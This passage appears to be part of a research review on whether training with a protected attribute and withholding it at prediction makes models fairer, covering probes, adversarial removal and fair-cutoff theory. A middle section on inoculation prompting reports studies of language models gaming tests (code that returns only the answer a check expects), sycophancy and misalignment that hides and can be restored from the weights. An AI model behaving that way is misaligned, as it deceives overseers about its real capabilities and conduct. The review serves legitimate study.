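Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average score of 56.7, so the cue only had to show which documents belong together. A one-hot code for race is just as arbitrary but much coarser, and coarseness does seem to matter. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), training with addresses matched the results of ordinary training on 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, after only 60 billion. Quality scores and broad topic labels brought no such gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only fine-grained labels speed up training. *Step 3.5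 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes applying the general idea with labels for content type, language, domain and source. A handful of racial categories is probably too coarse to help a grade predictor learn faster.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* trained models on artificial text, with and without labels describing the text's hidden properties. When tested on short texts without labels, the models trained with labels were worse at inferring these properties than the models trained without labels. On long texts, they did about equally well.

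This is a drawback for a language model, but it would be welcome for a protected attribute and in line with the Berkeley hypothesis. If the result carried over to grades, the strategy might work for students in their first semesters and stop working as their records grew. However, the experiment used artificial grammars, so it is weak evidence about grades.

### Instructions that disappear after training

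Inoculation prompting trains a model with an instruction that asks for the flaw in the training examples, then removes the instruction at test time. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* appeared in October 2025, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues.

Wichers and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to testing for a proxy effect. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review had tags for the topics it mentioned. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on the ambiance tag would do badly.

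During training, the researchers added a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews," then tested the model without it. The best version of the sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern, averaged over at least ten training runs. Sentences that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, helped much less. When the researchers put a sentence about ambiance back at test time, the inoculated model relied on the ambiance tag more than a model trained without inoculation did.

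This result supports one step of the Berkeley hypothesis. An extra input took up a misleading association, and the model then gave less weight to the feature that carried it. But the experiment withheld only the sentence and kept the ambiance tag. The sentence was also the same for every review, whereas race differs from student to student.

The cue in a test by Tan and colleagues is more like a group label, because it marked only some of the examples. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, half in Spanish and half in French. After training without an added instruction, the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. They then trained with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish examples only, and the resulting model reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent.

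Without the cue, the model treated every question as if it belonged to the unmarked half of the data, rather than mixing the two languages. If a grade predictor marked one racial group with a code and left the other unmarked, deleting the code could similarly give everyone the predictions for the unmarked group, which is equivalent to using the fixed reference value from the regression examples.

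### Why an instruction can absorb a pattern

Training changes a model only as far as the model's answers differ from the examples. If an instruction already produces the unwanted behavior, there is little left for training to change. Wichers and colleagues express this as

change without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

where k is the share of the training effect that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose a model shows some behavior in 10 percent of its answers, and 80 percent of the training examples contain it. Ordinary training raises the rate by 70 points. If an instruction already brings the rate to 70 percent, training adds only 10 points, and with k = 0.9, the rate without the instruction rises from 10 to 19 percent. The formula assumes that training fully reaches the level in the data. In line with it, the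 instructions that produced the most unwanted behavior before training usually worked best. The correlation was 0.90 in the restaurant test and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three others.

The model therefore has to know what the cue means beforehand. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" answers in capital letters and "Bob" in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these invented facts worked as inoculation only after the model had learned those facts.

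An LSTM that starts with random weights hasn't learned anything like this before training. It learns to use the race input at the same time as the grade inputs, so by the formula the race input has no head start in absorbing the group difference. But such prior learning isn't always required. Some instructions worked on a model that hadn't followed them before training, and the only explanation Wichers and colleagues offer is that the model is weak at following instructions.

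### When removing the instruction misleads

A model can also stop showing a behavior because its prompt no longer looks like the training prompts. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can have this effect. What the model learns, including what the developer wanted it to learn, stays tied to the prompt. They could not determine how much of inoculation's apparent success this explains, because the amount varied strongly across the seven setups they examined. Rewording the instruction during training sometimes restored the wanted behavior but often made inoculation much worse at suppressing the unwanted behavior. The Berkeley test has the same ambiguity, because the network had never seen an empty race input.

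An unwanted behavior can become less common without the model getting better at the task. Wichers and colleagues reported that inoculation made a small model less likely to agree with users' wrong answers to math problems. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the test to prevent shortcuts. With the instruction after the user's message, agreement fell by an average of 20.9 percentage points, but the model both rejected the error and gave the right answer in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases in every condition. It refused, avoided a clear answer or kept the user's reasoning while appearing to disagree. A fairness measure can hide the same problem, because the gap between groups also shrinks when predictions get worse for the group that had more accurate ones.

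The unwanted behavior usually remains in the network. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 2 percent of questions, compared with 11 percent for models without inoculation. With some other prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13 percent.

Later experiments were designed to fix these problems. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared putting the instruction in every training example with replacing it by a neutral prompt in some of them. Averaged over six setups, including neutral prompts preserved more of the wanted behavior and let through less of the unwanted behavior, though not in every setup. As with the web addresses, including examples without the cue helped.

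Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the instruction with an invented word. They trained an embedding for this word, used it to mark the flawed examples, and deleted it before release so that no user could type it. The model had also trained on examples without the word. In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, one model inoculated with an English instruction gave misaligned answers 32 percent of the time when asked for such advice in plain English. With the invented word, the rate was 0.1 percent.

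Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behavior rather than erasing it. An attacker with access to the network's weights could restore much of it in two of the three models they tested. So deleting the weights attached to race in a grade predictor wouldn't show that the remaining weights are free of group information.

They compared their method with GRAFT, which is closer to what the Berkeley hypothesis describes. GRAFT sends the training updates from flagged examples into a separate set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. In one test, they trained models on programs that cheat by returning only the answer that a visible check expects. Without protection, Google's Gemma model cheated on 98.5 percent of new problems. GRAFT reduced this to 2.3 percent, and the invented word reduced it to 5.4 percent. But deleting the parameters also removed useful skill. The GRAFT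 model solved only 32 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 63 percent for the model trained with the invented word.

To use GRAFT on grades, a developer would also have to decide which examples to flag. A program that cheats is itself a flawed example, but the difference between racial groups exists only across many students' records, and the network also learns something legitimate about grades from each record.

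### What plain deletion lacks

Most of the models that worked well without their cue had either been trained on some examples without it or combined their outputs for each of its values. The model for restaurant reviews had done neither, but its cue was a sentence it could already interpret. The Berkeley network met none of these conditions. The developer of a grade predictor could easily try either method, by hiding race for a tenth of the students in training or by running the trained network once for each racial category and averaging the results.

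There is little evidence that dropping a cue during training or averaging it out would make predictions fairer. Training on examples without the cue restored a language model's accuracy, but training on examples without race rewards a network for inferring race from grades. Averaging has better support. In the experiment with biographies, it reduced the TPR gap between men and women by about a quarter compared with an unaware model, but in the experiment with tweets, it left the gap almost unchanged.

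A developer who has group labels for training can also use them to rebalance the data, without making the group an input. Balanced training produced smaller gaps than equal averaging on both the tweets and the biographies, but lost some accuracy on the biographies. Oversampling did better than domain-independent training on the celebrity faces and worse on the object images. Any test of averaging on student records should therefore include a model trained on data balanced by racial group within each grade.

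## Do embeddings lose group information, and does fairness follow?

The experiments with dropped and averaged cues judged networks by their predictions. The Berkeley hypothesis also implies that the embeddings of a student's history should contain less information about race if race is a separate input in training. Very different embeddings can produce the same predictions, so researchers use probes to test this.

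### How a probe works

To probe a grade predictor, a researcher trains it, freezes its weights, runs several thousand students' records through it and saves each student's hidden state. The probe is a new classifier that learns to predict race from these hidden states alone. The probe's accuracy on students held out of its training data shows how much information about race it could extract.

That accuracy means little until we compare it with chance. Pacific Islanders were about 0.2 percent of Berkeley's students, so a probe that labels nobody a Pacific Islander is right about 99.8 percent of the time. Researchers avoid this problem by giving the probe equal numbers of people from each group, which puts chance at 50 percent, or by reporting the AUC, which is 50 percent for random guessing regardless of group size.

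A probe can also predict the group by detecting the outcome. Suppose 80 percent of happy tweets come from one group and 80 percent of sad tweets from the other. A probe that distinguishes happy tweets from sad ones can then predict the group correctly 80 percent of the time, even if the embedding contains nothing else about the writer. Balancing the groups within each outcome prevents this.

An embedding can contain group information even when a probe predicts the group no better than chance. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, each of which is +1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half. The two numbers have the same sign for everyone in group 1 and opposite signs for everyone in group 2. Neither number alone helps predict the group, so logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives both a weight of zero and does no better than chance. The product of the two numbers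 identifies the group exactly, because it is always +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 2.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found a real case of this in *Null It Out*. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the part of every vector that the classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling words that lean towards "he" from words that lean towards "she" had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. A probe's score is therefore a lower bound on what a better probe could find.

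### A fresh probe after adversarial training

The adversary, the second network in adversarial training, is a probe. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed that it can fail to predict the protected attribute while plenty of information about that attribute remains in the embeddings.

Elazar and Goldberg used an LSTM that reads a tweet word by word. Its last hidden state feeds a classifier that predicts either the tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age. The dataset's creators had inferred race from location and wording. The groups were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50 percent. After adversarial training, they froze the LSTM and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary. The table gives accuracy in percent.

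| Task and attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | Fresh probe, ordinary training | Fresh probe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's accuracy stayed near 50 percent. The fresh probe probably did better because it trained on a fixed network, whereas the adversary trained against one that changed at every step. Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over 50 percent in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy in the first row only from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, and even stronger adversarial settings made training unstable. On tweets outside the LSTM's training data, the probe reached 59.7 percent.

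Elazar and Goldberg also swapped parts between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. A probe identified race in 67.8 percent of cases when the ordinary LSTM was combined with the adversarially trained word embeddings, and in 59.3 percent when the adversarially trained LSTM was combined with the ordinary embeddings. Most of the information therefore came through the LSTM, and less through the embeddings of single words. Jiang and Pardos wrote about grade embeddings, but an LSTM may similarly assemble group information from grades that each reveal little, so a test of their hypothesis should also probe the hidden states.

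Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the probes on new data. Without adversarial training, the age probe was right 67.9 percent of the time on tweets from the original collection, but only 50 to 51 percent on blogs, reviews and other social media. The change of genre may explain part of that drop, but the gender probe also fell from 56.8 to 50.9 percent on tweets by 100 new authors. Much of what the probes had found was evidently specific to one sample of people. They did not retest race, so the earlier race result stands, but these drops show why a probe needs testing on people from outside the original sample.

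### What later methods removed

INLP edits finished embeddings using a linear classifier, so it can't remove patterns that only a nonlinear classifier can use. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), moves each embedding to a point where the network assigns the groups equal probability, then trains a new network and repeats. They tested it on tweets labeled by dialect and on the web biographies from the earlier profession experiments. Accuracy and probe scores are in percent, and TPR gaps are in percentage points.

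| Method | Tweets: probe | Tweets: TPR gap | Tweets: accuracy | Biographies: probe | Biographies: TPR gap | Biographies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 30.2 | 73.9 | 99.3 | 15.6 | 79.9 |
| INLP | 62.3 | 17.6 | 69.6 | 95.8 | 13.5 | 75.7 |
| IGBP | 56.5 | 9.2 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 9.9 | 78.8 |

Group information and disparities both fell here, and IGBP lowered accuracy by about 1 point. These results are the best evidence for the second half of the Berkeley hypothesis, that embeddings with less group information lead to fairer predictions. However, these methods search for group information and delete it, which supplying race as an input does not do. A probe could still identify gender in 70 percent of the biographies.

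When the attribute strongly predicts the target, erasing it has an unavoidable cost. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, express it as

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A)

The left side is the information the embedding Z contains about the target Y. The first term on the right is the information Z contains about the attribute A, and the second is the uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. Any information Z contains about Y either comes with information about the group or concerns differences within groups. Erasing group information from Z sets the first term to zero, which leaves only the differences within groups.

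Suppose 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, equally large group earn an A. Whether a student earns an A then has an entropy of 1 bit, and H(Y | A) is 0.47 bits, so an embedding without group information can reveal less than half of that information. At Berkeley, the attribute is a much weaker predictor. For two equally large groups with the base rates of White and African American students, about 61 and 42 percent, H(Y | A) is 0.97 bits out of 1, so the bound would hardly restrict a grade predictor.

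Li and colleagues also trained networks to recognize blond hair after removing every blond man and every non-blond woman from the training images, so that sex predicted hair color perfectly. On balanced test images, an ordinary network was 66.1 percent accurate, and six methods for removing bias scored between 63.2 and 66.8 percent. One of them was domain-independent training, the design that adds the scores of separate output layers. None of the six noticeably reduced the information about sex in the embeddings.

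Differences in base rates set a further limit on erasure. Complete erasure produces demographic parity, which *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) warns can severely reduce a predictor's accuracy when base rates differ. If a model predicts an A equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, which is 19 percentage points for the two Berkeley groups. The unaware model's error rates already add up to about 47 points, so this limit doesn't rule out erasure there either.

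### Gender in master's applications

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined what a model does with group information that stays in its embeddings. They used a standard OpenAI text-embedding model to embed the résumés, transcripts, letters and essays from 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. A probe predicted applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 percent. After the researchers used language models to neutralize names, pronouns, titles, family terms and the names of gendered organizations, the AUC was still 81.2 percent.

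Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the truth and added an artificial bias, raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They trained a regression model on the biased scores, without gender as an input. To measure its bias, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the two predictions. Their theorem gives the average difference:

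model's bias = bias with true scores + (men's average boost − women's average boost) × s

Here s is the average increase in the probability of "male", as judged from the embedding, when male cues replace the female ones in the input. The theorem requires the bias in the labels to depend only on gender, and the model to predict the biased scores as well as its embeddings allow. The model then reproduces the label bias in proportion to s, from none of it if the gender cues don't affect the embeddings (s = 0) to all of it if swapping the cues always raises the probability from 0 to 1 (s = 1).

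In these data, s was 0.912. With b = 1, the labels favored men by 2 points, and the model reproduced 1.82 of them. The bias with true scores was −0.67, in favor of women, so the model's total bias was about 1.2 points in favor of men. The measured biases matched the formula almost perfectly. With b = 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20 percent would have admitted almost no women.

Isley and colleagues did not try adding an explicit gender input, which could in principle absorb such a bias because the bias depends only on gender. But when embeddings reveal gender almost perfectly, a regression can split the bias between the gender input and the embedding weights, especially if it penalizes large weights, as theirs does. Deleting the gender input would then remove only part of the bias.

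The study also tested averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This removes all bias as measured by the rewritten applications, including the 0.67 points in favor of women. A model with richer features showed no such bias, which suggests that those points came not from unfair scoring but from the model using gender as a proxy for qualifications that the text embeddings missed. Averaging therefore penalized women, and the model admitted fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the researchers' own method did.

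Redaction turns both versions of an application into the same text, so the measured bias is zero by construction. A model can still infer gender from the remaining text and reproduce the label bias, and the test would not detect it.

The researchers' own method replaces the embeddings with a language model's scores for each application on 396 measures that admissions staff consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. It showed almost no bias and selected the most balanced and best-qualified classes. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because the researchers treated scores from the same program's admissions officers as the truth.

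### The audit of deep knowledge tracing

Dang and colleagues carried out the largest test of whether removing group information makes a sequence predictor fairer. Dang and colleagues trained four models that predict a student's next answer:

- DKT, an LSTM;
- DKVMN, which keeps a separate memory of how well the student knows each concept;
- SAKT, which uses attention, a mechanism that decides how much each past answer counts;
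- AKT, which also uses attention and learns a difficulty for every exercise.

The researchers used 15.9 million answers from 118,971 pupils on Eedi and 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 students in OULAD. They counted an OULAD result as correct if the score was at least 70. They trained each model in three ways: with ordinary training, with weights that balance every combination of group and outcome, and with an adversary. The table shows ABROCA for all three, and the overall AUC for ordinary and adversarial training. Reweighting changed the AUC by at most about 0.001.

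| Comparison | Model | ABROCA: ordinary | ABROCA: reweighting | ABROCA: adversarial | AUC: ordinary | AUC: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, disadvantaged and other pupils | DKT | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.765 | 0.759 |
| | DKVMN | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.757 | 0.752 |
| | SAKT | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.757 | 0.753 |
| | AKT | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.807 | 0.800 |
| OULAD, women and men | DKT | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
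| | DKVMN | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.841 | 0.839 |
| | SAKT | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.839 | 0.837 |
| | AKT | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.711 |

Under ordinary training, every model had a statistically significant ABROCA by socioeconomic status on Eedi, with an AUC 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points lower for disadvantaged pupils. ABROCA by gender on Eedi was at most 0.004. On OULAD, the gender difference remained significant after correction for multiple testing in three of the four models, while living in a deprived area made no significant difference.

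These conclusions depend on what counts as a correct answer. When Dang and colleagues lowered the threshold in OULAD from 70 to 60, the gender difference was no longer significant. At 40, the official pass mark, the differences by gender and area deprivation were both significant before correction.

AKT, the most accurate model on Eedi, also had the largest ABROCA. Without its learned exercise difficulties, its AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, in line with the other models. Group differences were larger on some individual skills than overall. AKT's median ABROCA across 195 skills was 0.029, compared with 0.018 when the researchers shuffled the group labels, and its highest ABROCA on any skill was 0.122.

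Neither remedy changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015 in any model that kept its accuracy. AKT's ABROCA fell to 0.004 in OULAD, but its AUC also fell by 13 points, and the improvement in ABROCA was not statistically significant. Adversarial training nevertheless appeared to remove all group information from the hidden states. An adversary that ignores the hidden state and always predicts the groups' shares performs at chance, which is an error of 0.536 on Eedi. With the full penalty, the actual adversary's error ended within 0.005 of chance. With a tenth of the penalty, it did learn something about gender from DKT's hidden states in OULAD, so it wasn't simply broken.

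Elazar and Goldberg's result suggests that Dang and colleagues' hidden states may contain more group information than the adversary could find, and Dang and colleagues do not report training a new probe to check. They suspect that the remaining ABROCA comes from other sources, such as noisier labels or less data for one group. That would explain the result well, because if disadvantaged pupils' answers are harder to predict, hiding which pupils are disadvantaged does not make those answers easier to predict.

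ABROCA also does not detect improvements that come only from shifting one group's scores relative to a common cutoff. The published mitigation results include only ABROCA and AUC, so either remedy might have narrowed TPR gaps without the table showing it.

### Fairer predictions with more group information

*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* reports the opposite pattern. The researchers trained image classifiers on celebrity faces to recognize one attribute, such as smiling, with a penalty for unequal rates of positive predictions between two groups, such as men and women. They trained classifiers for 72 pairs of target and protected attributes, using twelve penalty strengths for each pair. They then tested whether a linear probe could predict the protected attribute from the last layer.

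In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier for the probe to predict, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98 percent.

A network can equalize positive predictions by raising the scores of one group and lowering those of the other, for which it has to tell the groups apart. To show this, the researchers built a network that does so openly. One output scores the target, a second predicts the group, and the final score is

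target score + a₁ × predicted group + a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are constants chosen to bring the two groups' rates of positive predictions together. On some tasks, this formula closely reproduced the decisions of the penalized networks. Faces reveal gender much more clearly than grades reveal race, so a grade predictor would have a harder time doing the same.

An adversary found almost no group information in the knowledge-tracing audit, yet the disparity remained, whereas in the face classifiers the disparity shrank while group information grew. The two studies use different data and different measures of disparity, but in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) found both patterns within one experiment. They applied eight training methods to tweets and biographies and trained a new neural probe on each model's final layer. The table shows five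 of the methods, with TPR gaps in percentage points and probe accuracy in percent.

| Method | Tweets: TPR gap | Tweets: probe | Biographies: TPR gap | Biographies: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Adversarial training | 9.6 | 78.8 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| Contrastive training | 11.9 | 54.2 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| Adaptive resampling | 9.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
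| Gated model with true group | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 100.0 |

Contrastive training mixes the groups' embeddings while keeping different labels apart. On the biographies, it removed far more gender information than any other method in the table, yet the TPR gap was slightly larger than with ordinary training. Adaptive resampling, which changes how often training draws on each group's examples, narrowed the gap on both datasets without removing any group information. Across all the methods, the correlation between the two kinds of fairness was 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on the biographies. These correlations come from only eight methods with five runs each, so they can't rule out a moderate relationship, and the results for individual methods are stronger evidence.

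Even perfect erasure with equal base rates does not guarantee equal error rates. Elazar and Goldberg claim in an appendix that it does when groups and outcomes are balanced, but their proof establishes only demographic parity. Suppose two groups have 100 students each, and 50 in each group earn an A. A model is always right about group 1 and guesses at random for group 2. It predicts an A for about 50 students in each group, so a probe cannot use these predictions to identify a student's group. But the true positive rate is 100 percent in group 1 and 50 percent in group 2.

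### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have probed the embeddings of a predictor that received a protected attribute in training but not at prediction. The gated model in the last table comes closest, since it takes the group as an input. But Shen and colleagues probed its final layer, which contains the output of the group's own encoder, so a score of 100 percent was inevitable. They do not report a probe of the shared encoder, which would have been informative.

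Research on autoencoders offers indirect evidence. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) makes nearly the same argument as Jiang and Pardos, for an autoencoder whose decoder receives the attribute, but still adds an adversary to enforce the result. In the hospital data that Louizos and colleagues used, a nonlinear probe could detect patients' age group with or without the extra penalty on group differences, even though the network received age as an input. If supplying the attribute did not remove group information in a design that penalizes surplus information, it seems less likely to do so in an ordinary LSTM.

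A direct test would start with two LSTMs with the same design and training data, except that only one is trained with race. A third, trained with racial categories shuffled among students, would show how much the extra inputs change the embeddings even when they don't match the students' actual race. Each version would need several training runs.

Race enters every gate of the LSTM trained with it, so a probe of the hidden states would recover race from that input. To avoid this, the researcher would have to run every student's history through the network with the same racial category, and repeat this for each category. For the grade embeddings, the vector for an A in calculus is the same for every student who earned one, so the probe should receive the combined vector for a student's whole record.

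Newly trained linear and neural probes would then predict race from each network, with racial groups balanced within each grade. Testing them on students from a later semester would guard against patterns specific to one cohort. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) supports this precaution by proving that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it and every possible population. A probe on the raw records would show how much information about race the grades already contained.

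The first claim of the hypothesis would hold if probes did worse on the network trained with race than on both other networks, by more than the variation between training runs. The researcher would test the second claim by averaging the race-trained network's predictions over all racial categories and comparing the ranges of TPR and TNR with those of the unaware model.

Eedi and OULAD are public and record gender and disadvantage, so researchers could run this comparison without access to a university's files. In the knowledge-tracing audit, however, a weak adversary found no sign of gender in AKT's hidden states on OULAD, so these data may contain too little group information for any design to remove. Berkeley's records, where grades differ considerably by race, would be a better test.

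## Predictors trained with a fairness constraint but blind to group

In plain withholding, training aims only to reduce prediction error, so any narrowing of the gaps between groups is a side effect. Disparate learning processes also predict without the protected attribute, but they use it in training to push the groups' predictions closer together. Lipton and colleagues argue that a developer who wants smaller gaps would do better to use the attribute openly when predicting.

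### A constraint in place of an input

A disparate learning process uses training data with features x, outcomes y and a protected attribute z to learn a rule that makes decisions from x alone. Taken literally, this definition also covers withholding, where z is an input during training but not at prediction. But the methods that Lipton and colleagues analyze never use z as an input, even in training. Adversarial training at Berkeley belongs to this class, although its penalty affected the gaps only indirectly.

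The gap here is in selection rates, the share of each group that receives a positive decision. If an employer hires 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 75 percent. A "p-percent rule" requires the ratio to be at least p percent. A ratio of 100 percent is demographic parity, which differs from the equal TPR and TNR that Jiang and Pardos wanted.

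The experiments use a 2017 method by Zafar and colleagues. Selection rates are hard to optimize directly because they change only when someone crosses the cutoff, so the method instead reduces the correlation between the protected attribute and the prediction.

### Why separate cutoffs are more accurate

Suppose an applicant has a probability p of succeeding. Accepting the applicant is correct with probability p and rejecting is correct with probability 1 − p, so accepting adds 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions compared with rejecting. With no limit on the gap between groups, the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose p is above 50 percent. If the rule must accept a set number of people from each group, the most accurate choice is to accept those with the highest p in each group, which means using a separate cutoff for each group.

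In an invented example, five applicants from group a have chances of success of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30 percent, and five from group b have chances of 80, 55, 45, 35 and 20 percent.

| Rule | Accepted from group a | Accepted from group b | Expected correct decisions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 50 percent | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 80, 55 | 7.05 |
| Separate cutoffs | 90, 80, 70 | 80, 55, 45 | 6.75 |
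| A blind rule with the same selection rates | 90, 80, 70 | 80, 45, 35 | 6.35 |

Separate cutoffs reach parity by changing the two decisions that reduce accuracy the least. The blind rule also accepts three people from each group, but it does not use group membership, so it favors people whose records look typical of group b. It rejects the applicant with a 55 percent chance, whose record resembles those in group a, and accepts one with a 35 percent chance.

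Lipton and colleagues prove that, among rules with the same selection rates in each group, a blind rule is never more accurate than the best rule with a separate cutoff for each group, and the two are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions. This still holds if the developer must not reject any member of the disadvantaged group whom the unconstrained model would have accepted.

The proof assumes that the developer knows each person's true chance of success, given both features and group. In practice, the developer has to estimate these chances, which would be difficult for a group as small as Berkeley's Pacific Islanders. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcomes, even if they are biased. The theorem concerns selection rates. Lipton and colleagues note that separate cutoffs are also optimal for equalizing false positive rates, but that their results do not directly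 apply to some other criteria, such as equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates.

### Work experience and hair length

A simulation of 2,000 job applicants shows how a blind rule can harm the people it is supposed to help. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and an applicant with 10.2 years had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years and men 11. By the simulation's formulas, about 14 percent of the women and just over half of the men had more than 10.2 years. The data also include hair length, which had no effect on past hiring and averaged 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men on a scale from 0 to 35.

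The constrained method nearly equalized the hiring rates, with a ratio of 105 percent, by giving applicants credit for long hair. Several women with at least 12 years of experience lost places because their hair was short, while several long-haired men with too little experience gained places.

A simple rule of the same kind reproduces the pattern. Suppose the employer adds 0.6 times an applicant's hair length to their years of experience and hires everyone with a total above 18.5. This rule selects about a third of each group, as do separate experience cutoffs of 7 years for women and 13 for men. The table compares these rules for four invented applicants.

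| Applicant | Years of experience | Hair length | One cutoff (10.2 years) | Blind rule with hair length | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, short hair | 12 | 5 | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Woman, long hair | 8 | 20 | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| Man, short hair | 14 | 5 | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Man, long hair | 9 | 18 | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |

The blind rule rejects the more experienced woman and the more experienced man. Separate cutoffs keep the order of experience within each gender. They also disadvantage some applicants, since men with between 10.2 and 13 years of experience would qualify under the single cutoff. But the employer can at least state openly who these men are and why they are rejected.

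Hair length reveals gender only partly. If the features x determined the attribute z completely, so that z = g(x), any rule f(x, z) could be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions using only x. A flexible enough model trained under a parity constraint could learn such a rule, because it gives the best accuracy at parity. Lipton and colleagues argue that this model should be as legally suspect as one that receives the attribute directly. They add that the constraint gives developers a reason to include features that predict the group, even if those features don't help predict the outcome.

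### Results on real data

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 applications to a computer science master's program at a US university. Faculty had rated men and women above the bar at almost the same rate. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the positive decisions for women to negative. They then trained logistic regression models on features such as country of origin, interests and test scores, but not gender.

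The constrained method raised the selection ratio from the unconstrained model's 71.4 percent to 77.6 percent. Separate cutoffs for men and women reached only slightly more, 78.3 percent, at the same accuracy. But the constrained method could go no higher, whereas separate cutoffs could reach about 100 percent while losing less than 1 percent of accuracy. The other features predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.59, so a rule that couldn't use gender had little information about it. Of the 43 test applicants whom the constraint moved from acceptance to rejection, five were women with records more typical of men.

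The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The protected attribute is gender in the income and credit data and marital status in the others. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the ratio reached with separate cutoffs at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Outcome to predict | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained | Ratio, unconstrained | Ratio, constrained | Ratio, separate cutoffs |
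|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 85 | 85 | 31 | 29 | 52.9 |
| Response to bank marketing | 89 | 89 | 82 | 102 | 100.3 |
| Credit card default | 82 | 74 | 88 | 85 | 100.0 |
| Employee departure | 87 | 86 | 65 | 69 | 100.4 |
| Customer departure | 80 | 79 | 49 | 84 | 100.2 |

On the bank marketing data, the constraint reached parity with no visible loss of accuracy, so separate cutoffs could not improve on it. It also closed most of the gap on the customer departure data. On the credit card default data, it lowered both the accuracy and the ratio. Lipton and colleagues describe this as the exception, but the ratio also fell slightly on the income data. They attribute such failures to the method's approximations, so a better constrained method might narrow the difference. The theorem guarantees only that no blind method can beat the best separate cutoffs.

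### What carries over to plain withholding

The accuracy theorem applies to any rule that ignores the group, including one trained with the protected attribute but used without it. Separate cutoffs for each group could match the selection rates of any such rule and be at least as accurate. The theorem does not establish whether training with the attribute and then withholding it is better or worse than never using it, because both methods produce rules that ignore the group.

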